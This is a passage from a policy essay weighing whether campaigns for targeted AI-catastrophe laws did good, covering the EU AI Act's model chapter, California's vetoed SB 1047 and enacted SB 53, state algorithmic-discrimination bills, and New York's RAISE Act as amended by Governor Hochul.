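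It is harder to say how much the advocates improved it. Mazzini told TVBS News that without ChatGPT the chapter on general-purpose models "would never have existed". Uuk thinks ChatGPT made a known problem politically impossible to ignore. Both men have a stake in the answer. Mazzini regrets how the law turned out and blames the rush, while Uuk's employer spent years lobbying for these provisions. Still, their accounts are compatible. The French text and the Council's position show that the Act would have covered general-purpose AI without ChatGPT, but only by extending the rules on uses. ChatGPT then made a separate chapter likely, regardless of who was lobbying.

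The advocates can most plausibly claim credit for the contents of that chapter. Without them, the Parliament would probably still have asked for transparency and copyright duties, which had support from groups worried about bias, consumers or artists. The AI Now Institute wanted to go further and treat the models as high-risk, which would have brought them under the costlier part of the law. A separate tier for the few most capable models, with duties to test for large-scale harm, is much closer to what people worried about catastrophes wanted. But some of the credit belongs to Biden's order, which Mazzini says played a key role in the choice of a computing threshold.

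They may also have helped the rest of the Act pass. The Future of Life Institute's lobbying in 2022 covered more than catastrophes. In its newsletter, the institute argued for the French text partly because large models often show gender and racial bias, and its allies in the October letter wanted a strong Act overall. Mazzini has also said that apocalyptic scenarios added to the time pressure in 2023, when "everyone was keen to pass a law fast" before the Commission's and the Parliament's terms ended the following spring. Without that pressure, legislators might have trimmed the high-risk rules or run out of time.

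The events of November 2023 count against this. The governments that objected to the model rules were happy to regulate uses, and a deal without the model rules would probably have been easier to reach. If the model rules affected the high-risk rules at all, they delayed them, and for a few weeks they put the whole Act in danger. The Parliament also pressed for the ban on emotion recognition in schools, which Mazzini considers too rigid, but he links the ban to concerns about privacy and accuracy, not catastrophes.

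Feeding a bad law matters less when the law is nearly certain to pass anyway, as the earlier calculation shows. Suppose the high-risk rules had a 95 per cent chance of passing without the advocates, with the same invented values of −10 for a bad broad law and +6 for a targeted one. The advocates could have raised the chance of the high-risk rules by at most 5 points, which would do 0.5 of harm. They would offset that harm by raising the chance of the systemic-risk duties by a little over 8 points. The advocates would have had little to gain if ChatGPT had made those duties almost certain as well, but the three governments' opposition had left the duties far from certain before the December deal.

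This leaves out any effect on how strict the high-risk rules were or how long they will last. Putting both kinds of rule in one Act may make the costly high-risk rules harder to repeal, because people who value the model rules will defend the whole Act. So far the EU has treated the two separately, postponing the high-risk rules and enforcing the model rules.

Someone can therefore think the AI Act as a whole does more harm than good and still think the campaign for the model rules did good. A member of the European Parliament with that view faced a different choice in the final vote in 2024, because rejecting the Act would have meant losing the model rules too.

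Silicon Continent would have preferred a careful, separate process for general-purpose models. The resulting law might have been clearer, and people who care only about catastrophes could have supported it without also having to support rules for hiring software. But the AI Act took three years to negotiate. At that pace, a separate law proposed in 2024 would have passed in 2027, and its supporters would have been asking for new duties while the EU was postponing existing ones.

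## California's SB 1047: would its defeat bring something worse?

The EU started with a broad AI law, and people worried about AI catastrophes had to get rules for the most capable models added to it. California's legislature instead passed a separate, targeted bill, SB 1047, in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Some of the bill's supporters warned its opponents that they would regret winning, because the laws that came next would be broader and more damaging. That warning can now be checked against two years of state legislation.

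### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon that a model had helped someone make. The term also included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little supervision in ways that would be criminal for a human.

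Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety plan with secrets removed. Before releasing the model or deploying it internally, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm. The bill would have banned release if the risk was unreasonable. It would also have required reasonable care, the standard courts apply in negligence cases, and let a court compare a developer's plan with its rivals' plans.

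From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to identify any customer who bought enough of it to train a covered model. If a violation hurt someone or threatened public safety, the fine could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the model's computing power, or $10 million if that power cost $100 million. For later violations, the limit was 30 per cent.

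Readers of the bill disagreed about how much it did. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI in his newsletter, thezvi, and thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, said the bill mainly told companies to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, called it sweeping in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He listed liability, an auditing industry with its own regulator, whistleblower rules, a public computing cluster and the checks on cloud customers, which he said had barely come up in the debate. Mowshowitz was describing the main part of the bill, and Ball was right that it covered much more.

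Mowshowitz used share prices to judge how much the bill would cost AI companies. On 17 September 2024 the odds that Newsom would sign it fell from 46 to 20 per cent on the betting site Polymarket, and he found no substantial movement in the shares of the large AI companies or the chipmaker Nvidia. The shares hardly moved after the veto either. Investors evidently expected the bill to have little effect on the industry as a whole. But compliance costs of a few tens of millions of dollars would be too small to show in the share price of a company worth trillions, and share prices don't measure the effect on unlisted start-ups.

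### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it did not take into account whether a company used a system in a high-risk setting, for important decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

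Newsom was signing many other AI laws at the time. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) gives the total as 17 in 30 days but lists 18, the same number as MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. The laws covered subjects such as sexual deepfakes, digital copies of performers, information about training data, and health insurers' use of AI to review treatment. The governor's announcement also named three academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who would help the state work out rules for the most capable models.

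Few people who followed the bill believed Newsom vetoed it for being too narrow. Shortly before the veto, he had said he worried about the bill's chilling effect on the industry. Mowshowitz thought Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a broader bill, and attributed the veto to lobbying, fear for the industry or Newsom's presidential ambitions.

### What people expected next

Mowshowitz did take one part of the message seriously, Newsom's preference for regulating uses. He wrote that Newsom was going to sign AI laws "one way or another", and any that did not target the most capable models would look like the EU's. He expected an ever-growing list of things that businesses using AI must ensure or prevent, which would burden the small firms and academics that SB 1047 had left alone and do almost nothing about catastrophes. He called the opponents' victory potentially one of the biggest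 regulatory own goals in history. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond also predicted that the opponents would regret refusing the narrow approach. He guessed that California's next attempt would be a "SAG-AFTRA bill from hell", a reference to the actors' union.

Like Mowshowitz, Ball dreaded use-based AI laws. He warned that governments would demand paperwork for every valuable use of AI, whether or not anyone was at risk. Yet he thought Newsom was wise to veto SB 1047, because he was comparing it with a smaller, targeted law, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with the use-based laws he expected. Ball suggested breaking the bill into pieces and considering audits, whistleblowers and transparency separately. He bet that if people on both sides worked on any one of these, "something sensible would emerge".

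Rob Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, asked whether people worried about extinction should now join a popular front behind a single large bill, combining SB 1047 with what unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation wanted. Such an alliance had already begun to form. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that more than 125 people from the entertainment industry had urged Newsom to sign. Ball pointed out that some of them supported the bill despite dismissing the possibility of catastrophe. He hoped safety advocates would refuse to join such an alliance. So did Mowshowitz, who would accept other groups' demands as part of a compromise but would not treat the harm a bill did as a reason to support it.

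Mowshowitz and Hammond claimed that SB 1047 would have displaced worse laws. Wiblin's popular front would instead have lent the safety advocates' support to those laws.

### Texas, Virginia and Colorado

Broad bills did come, with twelve states considering them in February 2025, according to *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (Ball, 2025). They aimed to stop algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI that disadvantages people because of race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. A business that used AI as a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like would have to write a risk-management plan and an impact assessment for each use. To gauge the cost, Ball used a European estimate that the EU's act would add 5 to 15 per cent to what companies spend on AI. The estimate predates ChatGPT and concerns a different law, so it is only a rough guide to what the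 state bills would cost.

Texas went furthest. The Republican representative Giovanni Capriglione released a draft in October 2024, and Ball pointed out on Hyperdimensional that it outlawed any system that could infer a person's emotions without consent, as every chatbot can. The version Capriglione filed in December, HB 1709, required developers, cloud companies and business users to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, whatever the size of the model, and gave a new state council power to write binding rules. Ball wrote that an employer might need seven separate assessments to fill one job, from the advertisement to the salary offer. He judged the bill much more aggressive than SB 1047.

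Supporters of the Texas bill disagreed that it was extreme. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Fortune that it was far less burdensome than the EU's act and ought to be tougher. He feared that employers would escape it by having a person rubber-stamp the software's recommendations (Meyer 2025, *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*). People who worry mainly about discrimination would not call such a law the worse outcome.

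On 14 March 2025 Capriglione replaced the bill with HB 149, which dropped the high-risk category and the impact assessments and took away the council's power to make rules (MultiState, *Texas AI Bill 2.0*, 2025). A company would now break the law on discrimination only if it intended to discriminate. By the time Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 22 June, most of the private sector's original duties were gone, according to K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025). The law still has some force, because one unsworn complaint is enough for the attorney general to demand a company's documents (Ferraro and Saber, *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, 2025). Ferraro and Saber expect the law to put many firms under review but punish few, partly because a firm has 60 days to fix a problem first.

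Virginia's legislature passed a bill of the same type, HB 2094, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. Colorado was the only state to enact one in full. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 while complaining of its "complex compliance regime", and it was due to take effect in February 2026. A state task force spent months trying to improve the act and reported firm disagreement over what counted as a substantial factor. Polis and other leaders then asked for a delay, and the legislature postponed it to June 2026. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the legislature repealed it and passed a narrower law.

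### Why the broad bills came and why they failed

The bills had little to do with the veto. Colorado enacted its law four months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and similar bills had already failed that year in Connecticut and Virginia. The bills came from a working group of legislators from many states, convened by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies technology policy. Ball blames the Forum for the bills, though it denies coordinating them. Legislators had been hearing about biased algorithms since well before ChatGPT, and they could copy from the EU's act. Virginia's list of exemptions repeated the EU's almost word for word. In IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, Capriglione says that states felt they had been slow to pass privacy laws and did not want to be late again.

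Bills that required an impact assessment for every consequential use of AI were hard to pass because they covered so many businesses. SB 1047 would have bound a handful of AI companies and the firms that rent them computers, while these bills would have reached employers, banks, insurers and landlords across a whole state, all of whom could complain to the governor. Free-market groups called the Texas bill a "blue-state model", according to Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*, and President Trump's return to office gave that complaint more weight among Republicans. *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), from the Transparency Coalition, which wants stronger AI laws, also cites the change of administration as an obstacle, along with the technology lobby's new determination to defeat any rules.

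Much of the resistance to state AI laws came from governors of both parties. Polis, a Democrat, wanted to delay Colorado's act, and Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed Virginia's. The threat of a veto had already stopped Connecticut's bill in 2024. Mowshowitz had expected public demand to force some law through. In a poll whose wording Ball helped write, 62 per cent of respondents supported SB 1047 and 25 per cent opposed it. But Mowshowitz conceded that most voters had thought little about the subject, which makes it easy for a governor to disappoint them.

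### A wrong forecast, or a warning that worked?

A forecast of bad laws can fail because people heed it. In February 2025 Ball predicted that, unless the course changed, AI would be the most heavily regulated general-purpose digital technology in American history within a year or two. He was also among those trying to change that course. His essays on the Texas bill appeared before Capriglione rewrote it, and Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute, who had criticised the first version, praised the second as a "sensible course correction". Nobody can say how much of the change Ball caused, but Capriglione's cuts closely match the critics' arguments, and Ball's warning deserves some of the credit.

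Mowshowitz addressed his warning to the opponents of SB 1047, because he wanted them to come back and help write a targeted law while they could. Most of the industry groups did not. When a narrower bill reached the Assembly a year later, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and three more business groups would support it only if the legislature amended it further. The industry groups fought targeted and broad laws alike, and mostly got what they wanted. So the failure of the broad laws can't be explained by SB 1047's opponents taking his advice.

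His forecast also required the veto to make the broad laws more likely, but there is hardly any evidence that it did. Suppose an opponent in September 2024 expected SB 1047 to do 1 unit of harm and a broad state law to do 10. Accepting SB 1047 as insurance made sense only if it would lower the chance of the broad law by more than 10 percentage points. Signing the bill was not going to lower the chance of a broad law in Texas by that much, and it could not undo an act that Colorado had already passed. It is more plausible that the veto had this effect within California, where Newsom had asked for use-based rules. Two state agencies adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, but both had started work on them before the veto.

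So the opponents lost little by ignoring him. They were also lucky, since they could not have known in September 2024 who would win the presidential election or how hard the new administration would push against state AI laws.

### What California passed instead

The expert group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener rebuilt his bill around its recommendations. Newsom signed the new bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented it as building on the report he had called for, and Lawfare, a site on law and security, describes SB 53's success as shaped by SB 1047's failure. The table compares the texts of the two bills, using the copy of SB 53 in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

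| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies | Every developer of such a model | Main duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow; must be enough to meet the duty of reasonable care | Publish and follow; the developer chooses the standards |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban |
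| Shutdown | Must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; must describe any use of outside testers |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Cloud companies | Must identify large customers | No duty |
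| Highest fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. In MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener sums up the main change as "No liability". Victims can still sue for negligence after a disaster, but SB 53 leaves out the power SB 1047 would have given the attorney general to sue before a company released something dangerous. SB 53 also defines incidents more narrowly. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, whenever the theft clearly raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the highest fine is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue, and smaller developers face no fine.

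SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in a few places. SB 1047 tied its large fines to actual harm or an imminent threat, so a company that merely failed to publish its plan would probably have faced only a court order. Under SB 53, the state can fine that company. SB 53 also requires a public report for each new model that summarises its risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. SB 1047 would have required an assessment before internal use and a yearly statement to the attorney general.

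In his veto message, Newsom faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, and he then signed a new act with the same computing threshold and an added exemption for companies with less revenue. Mowshowitz was right to doubt that reason for the veto, but he based his prediction of use-based rules on the rest of the message, which was no better a guide to what Newsom would sign.

SB 53 kept changing for political reasons after the experts had finished. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists what the sponsors gave up to reduce opposition: independent audits from 2030, fines of up to $10 million, and protection for contractors who report dangers. Ball's guess that something sensible would emerge from the separate pieces was therefore right about transparency and whistleblower protection, which passed, but not about audits. Jack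 Clark of the AI company Anthropic had called the core of SB 1047 a duty to write safety policies, plus "some way of checking" that companies follow them. SB 53 keeps the duty to write policies, but relies on whistleblowers and whatever companies choose to disclose to check that they are followed.

### Did the veto cost safety?

If every duty in SB 1047 would have done some good, its defeat clearly brought something worse, because California got a weaker law a year later. If the audits, the cloud checks and the threat of lawsuits would have done more harm than good, the veto may have improved matters, but the lost year still counts against it. Suppose only the ten years from 2025 matter, and SB 53 is worth 0.6 a year, the figure used earlier for a weak bill. SB 53 starts in 2026, so it gives nine years and a total of 5.4. SB 1047 would have given ten years, so the veto did good only if SB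 1047 was worth less than 0.54 a year. For that to be true, the extra duties would have had to do enough net harm to cancel more than a tenth of the value of the duties the two bills share.

The defeat of SB 1047 may have led to something worse. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and an obstacle to open models. Anyone can download and run an open model, and its developer cannot switch off those copies. The final text of SB 1047 partly addressed this by limiting the duty to models the developer controlled. The loss of the audits is harder to dismiss. They would have started in January 2026, and in 2025 the legislature did not pass even a version that postponed them to 2030. Losing the audits probably hurt safety advocates more than waiting a year did.

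The campaign for SB 1047 was still worthwhile. Newsom appointed the experts on the day he vetoed the bill, and the Assembly committee traces SB 53 directly to their report. Without the campaign, he would have had no veto to soften by appointing them, and California quite possibly would have had no targeted law in 2025. The campaign may also have had the drawback of helping other groups that wanted laws of their own, although the bills on deepfakes and digital copies of performers were already moving in the same session.

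Something like the coalition Wiblin asked about also formed. The committee records support for SB 53 from labour, civil society, AI safety groups and Anthropic, and the act gives labour organisations three seats on a body that will plan a public computing cluster. But the supporters did not add the unions' wider demands to the bill, which dealt with catastrophes throughout and passed the Senate 37 to 0.

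## New York's RAISE Act: rejecting a bill for a better one not on offer

California's governor said he vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered too little. Critics of New York's targeted bill instead thought it was badly drafted, or that Congress should write the rules. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, replied that they were turning down a decent law for a better one that nobody was offering. Neither side discussed the possibility that New York's governor would sign the bill on condition that the legislature replace almost all of its text, which is what eventually happened.

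### The bill of June 2025

Two Democrats, Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The bill (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train models above 10^26 operations. It also counted smaller models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its output, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

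The bill required a company to write a safety protocol and publish it, with secrets removed, before using or releasing a frontier model. The company also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". It could not release a model that would still create such a risk. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The cause had to be a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

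Companies had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The attorney general could sue for up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. Private citizens could not sue under the act.

### Four objections and a case for Congress

Shortly before the bill passed, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier raised four main objections in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (2025). He thought a giant company could treat a $10 million fine as a cost of doing business, while a smaller one might not survive it. He expected a short-staffed attorney general to go after smaller companies because they have fewer lawyers. He also objected that, because nobody agrees on which protections are "reasonable" or "appropriate", state judges with little training in AI would decide, and later courts might feel bound by their mistakes. He doubted that there were enough qualified people to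 carry out the yearly independent audits, and if other states copied the bill, companies might face a separate audit for each one.

Frazier concluded that regulation should be federal. Dean Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein had argued for this a year earlier, when California was debating SB 1047, in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024). They argued that a state with a large budget deficit might not be able to hire the experts it needed, and that state legislators had no access to classified intelligence. They also argued that different state rules would hamper a national industry, since companies sell the same model everywhere. Their most basic reason was that one state should not decide how much risk the whole country takes, least of all California, where most of the developers are.

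Their proposal was limited to overriding state rules on the models themselves. They were content to let states differ over AI in hiring or customer service, though they expected some of those rules to be overridden too where the line was unclear. The proposal would have blocked SB 1047 and left most of Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination in place, although Ball later spent months attacking laws of that type. They also opposed waiting to see whether state laws became a problem before overriding them, arguing that AI companies plan their investments years ahead, so even a few years under bad rules could do lasting damage.

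### Salib's reply

Salib shares the critics' low opinion of most AI regulation. He argued that their complaints about the RAISE Act did not justify opposing it, but he did not say the complaints were false. His argument has four steps.

He first observed that the complaints "tip easily into fully general objections" that one could raise against any law. All laws contain some vague terms, all regulators are short of money, and any fine hurts a small firm more than a large one.

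He then argued that the bill did well on the points the critics cared about. Few start-ups spend $100 million on computing, and those that do can afford to write a safety plan. Companies would choose their own safeguards, and the bill's limits on fines and ban on private lawsuits would keep their legal risk down. He thought the critics would agree that the average AI bill is "horrible", so if this one failed, they should expect Congress to pass something worse, or nothing.

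He answered the fear of a patchwork of state laws by saying that no state yet had a law on catastrophic risk, so New York's would have no other state law to conflict with. He argued that other states would find it easier to copy New York's law than to write their own, and that Congress could override the state laws later if they did conflict.

Finally, he thought no federal law was coming. President Trump had rescinded Biden's order on AI, and Vice President Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them. Salib therefore argued that rejecting the bill makes sense only for someone who can describe a better law and has reason to believe that Congress will pass it. He thought the critics had done little to meet either condition.

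### Which objections also apply to the alternative

An objection that applies to every law helps in choosing between two laws only if the problem is worse in one of them. Such an objection can still be true, and several together might be a case against regulating at all. Frazier's complaints can be sorted by whether they would also apply to the federal law he preferred.

A federal law would also be vague, because Congress can't spell out which safeguards work if researchers don't agree on them. It would face the same shortage of auditors too, though that objection to the RAISE Act was already out of date. The first draft, which the New York State Senate printed in March 2025, required a yearly audit, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

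The March draft capped fines at 5 per cent of what a company had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and at 15 per cent for later violations. A company that had spent $100 million would have paid at most $5 million for a first violation, and one that had spent $2 billion at most $100 million. This answers Frazier's complaint about fines for both small and large companies, but the legislature replaced the percentages with fixed limits. A critic could reasonably ask the legislature to restore the better provision.

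The complaints about states are different, because a federal law would avoid them. A federal agency can hire more specialists than an attorney general's office, and Congress represents the whole country. These were the strongest objections to the RAISE Act, but they depended entirely on Congress acting. Frazier also asked whether the act met "the ideal aims of AI regulation" and answered no, which is the comparison with an ideal that Demsetz warned against.

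Some critics made only general complaints, but Will Rinehart (2025) argued in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* that the bill was wrong to treat AI models as the main point at which to prevent harm. This objection would not apply to, for example, a law requiring laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA. If he is right, the bill would achieve little even if it were better drafted.

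### Better than the average bill

Salib's comparison with the average AI bill is the weakest part of his argument. On the scale used earlier, where having no law scores 0 and a bad broad law scores −10, a bill worth −2 would be far better than average and still not worth passing. The quality of other bills matters only if defeating this one makes them more likely to pass. The average bill is also a poor guide to the average law, since most bills fail and legislators often cut back the rest, as they did in Texas.

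Salib's stronger argument is that the bill was better than nothing. It would take some staff time at a few very rich companies, and it might prevent a disaster. Anyone who takes the disasters seriously should find this persuasive, and Salib assumed that his opponents took them seriously. But Ball and Rozenshtein had written that they were more optimistic than the people who feared catastrophe. They conceded that for someone convinced of a substantial near-term risk, SB 1047 and laws like it "are a good bet".

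They also suggested that Congress might have deliberately chosen not to regulate models, since a Senate working group had studied the subject and given such rules low priority. If so, the lack of a federal law was a national decision that the states ought to respect, and Salib's demand for evidence that Congress would act is irrelevant. The disagreement was therefore more about how dangerous AI is and who should decide than about how one bill was drafted.

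### What the governor did

Salib treated the choice as one between this bill and nothing better, but New York's procedure also lets the governor negotiate changes to a bill the legislature has passed. MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* explains that lawmakers usually wait for the governor to request a bill, which can take until the end of the year. After negotiating, the governor signs the bill as it stands, and the legislature passes the agreed changes, called chapter amendments, in its next session.

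By the time Governor Kathy Hochul took up the RAISE Act in December 2025, California had enacted SB 53. She proposed replacing the whole bill with SB 53's text nearly word for word, according to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. The sponsors thought this too weak to accept, and the two sides were deadlocked for a while (Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025)). She signed the bill on 19 December after agreeing to strengthen her version, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, set out in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026).

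| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's first offer | Law from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban | No such ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| What counts as an incident | Events that show an increased risk | Mostly events that have caused harm | Mostly events that have caused harm |
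| Distilled models | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Highest fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors won the shorter deadline, and a company must report as soon as it has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) adds that companies must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, where Hochul's version would have required them to describe only how they approach them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the law and can make rules, which California's agency mostly cannot. The largest developers must register with the office and pay its costs.

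The final law is much weaker than the bill. It drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and the duty to have appropriate safeguards. As under SB 53, a company must follow its published plan but chooses the standards in it. The amendments also delayed the start by more than nine months, since the original bill would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it.

The wording taken from SB 53 goes further than the bill in a few places. It sets a lower threshold for a catastrophe and requires regular reports on the risks from models that the largest developers use internally.

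### Did opposing the bill improve it?

Frazier could count some of the changes as improvements. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue cannot be fined, so the attorney general has no reason to pursue them. The law also drops vague duties that judges would have had to interpret. The state has budgeted $10.4 million to put the law into effect, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, and in November 2026 the attorney general announced a special AI unit to enforce it (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Nobody can yet tell how well this will work, because the duties begin on 1 January 2027.

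But his worry about the largest companies has become more serious. A company with $50 billion in revenue might have ignored a $10 million fine, and the limit for a first violation is now $1 million, or 0.002 per cent of that revenue. The legislature removed the vagueness by deleting the duties rather than clarifying them, so a critic who wanted a precise rule against releasing dangerous models got no such rule.

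It is hard to know how much the opposition influenced this. Industry groups campaigned for a veto, and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one of them had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York that year. Shortly before Hochul's decision, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released an advertisement attacking Bores. An anonymous source told Lapowsky that the fund had scared Hochul, while Hochul's spokesperson said she judges bills on their merits.

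Hochul complained in her memorandum of broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Frazier had written something similar. But she also had a ready-made text in SB 53, which a Democratic governor had signed and the big companies already had to follow. Without SB 53, the same pressure might have led to a veto or smaller changes. Her first offer went further than the local industry group, Tech:NYC, had asked, since the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's.

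The sponsors too gained by refusing an offer, and in their case it is clearer that the refusal led to the gains. They held out for a few days against a proposal they had heard was final, and most of what they won had not been in it. They could do this because they were negotiating the text directly and there was still time for another offer before the deadline. An outside critic who calls for the whole bill to fail has neither advantage.

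Critics who wanted a better targeted law also had a chance to ask for one earlier. Bores told Transformer that he had sent drafts to the leading AI companies before introducing the bill and that some replied with substantial comments. He also said that certain venture capital groups chose not to propose changes and later spent money to defeat the bill. Between March and June, the legislature removed the audits and narrowed the circumstances in which a developer would be responsible for harm that someone else caused with its model.

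By December 2025, less was also at stake. California already required the same companies to publish safety plans, which New Yorkers could read online. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between Hochul's first version and a veto. The final law adds faster reports, a second state that can sue, and an office with power to write rules. These additions are worth having, but they are worth much less than the first such law in the country would have been.

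### From one state law to three

Salib was right that one state law creates no patchwork, but California enacted its law before Hochul decided on New York's bill, so his argument no longer applied there. Illinois followed in July 2026, making three state laws in just over nine months.

Someone judging the first law by its marginal effect should also count the later laws it makes more likely. Suppose a second and a third state law would each cost the industry 1 unit more than they are worth, and the first law makes each 30 percentage points more likely. The first law then carries an expected net cost of 0.6 units, even though it conflicts with no other law when it passes. If the later laws do more good than harm, the same effect counts in the first law's favour.

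California's SB 53 clearly affected the content of the later laws. New York took its definitions from it, and Illinois's legislators modelled their act on both states' laws. SB 53 probably had less effect on whether the later laws passed, at least in New York, where the legislature had voted for the RAISE Act three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Salib's forecast that states would copy one another has held up well so far. All three laws use the same computing threshold and $500 million revenue threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that New York had harmonised its rules with California's instead of adding to a patchwork, and Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment for the same reason.

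Each later state has added to the law it copied. New York shortened California's deadline for incident reports, and Illinois copied the shorter one. Illinois is also the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 (Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026)). A company can meet most of the duties by following the strictest version of each, so complying with all three laws costs much less than three times as much as complying with one. It still has to file with three sets of officials. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposed that states exchange confidential reports through a system that financial regulators already use.

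Frazier's doubts about auditors will get a proper test in Illinois. TechNet, an industry coalition, raised a related worry that the state's bill would make private firms reach highly subjective judgements. Anthropic and members of both parties still supported the bill.

New York may also add to its law. In September 2026 Hochul said she was considering requiring emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who feared that a weak law would end the discussion, though she has not yet proposed a bill.

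Ball and Rozenshtein's objection about who decides is still nearly as strong as when they made it. They warned that one state's rules could become the national standard, as California's did for car emissions. Illinois lawmakers now present something similar as an achievement. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports their estimate that the three states have about 20 per cent of the US population and 40 per cent of its AI market, enough to set a standard in practice. Most Americans had no vote in any of the three legislatures, though they also had no vote on the risks, which would reach them whatever the states did.

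### Waiting for Congress

Salib's forecast about Congress has been correct for eighteen months. As of December 2026, no federal law required developers to guard against catastrophes, so anyone who rejected the RAISE Act in favour of a federal law would still be waiting for one.

His reasons have held up less well. He expected the Trump administration's hostility to AI safety rules to last for years, perhaps through a Vance presidency. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that officials who had spent months dismissing the security risks of AI began to take them seriously after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability in cyberattacks, in April 2026. The political outlook changed in ten months, and a single model seems to have caused much of the change. This is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of inaction as well as of action.

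The critics would have needed to be very confident that action would follow. In the earlier example, refusing the weak law made sense only if the chance of getting the strong one two years later was above 75 per cent. Few people would have been that confident in 2025. LawAI, a legal research institute, had judged in an earlier post that talks on a federal deal would most likely produce nothing.

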